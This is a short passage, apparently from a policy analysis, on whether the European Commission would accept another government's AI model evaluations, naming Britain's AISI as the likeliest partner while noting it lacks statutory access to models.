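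The hardest decision is whether the European Commission will accept another government's evaluation in place of its own. The Commission would have to trust the other country's evaluators and protect any trade secrets the two exchanged. Britain is the most plausible first partner because AISI has the expertise, but without a statute it can't guarantee AISI access to the model.
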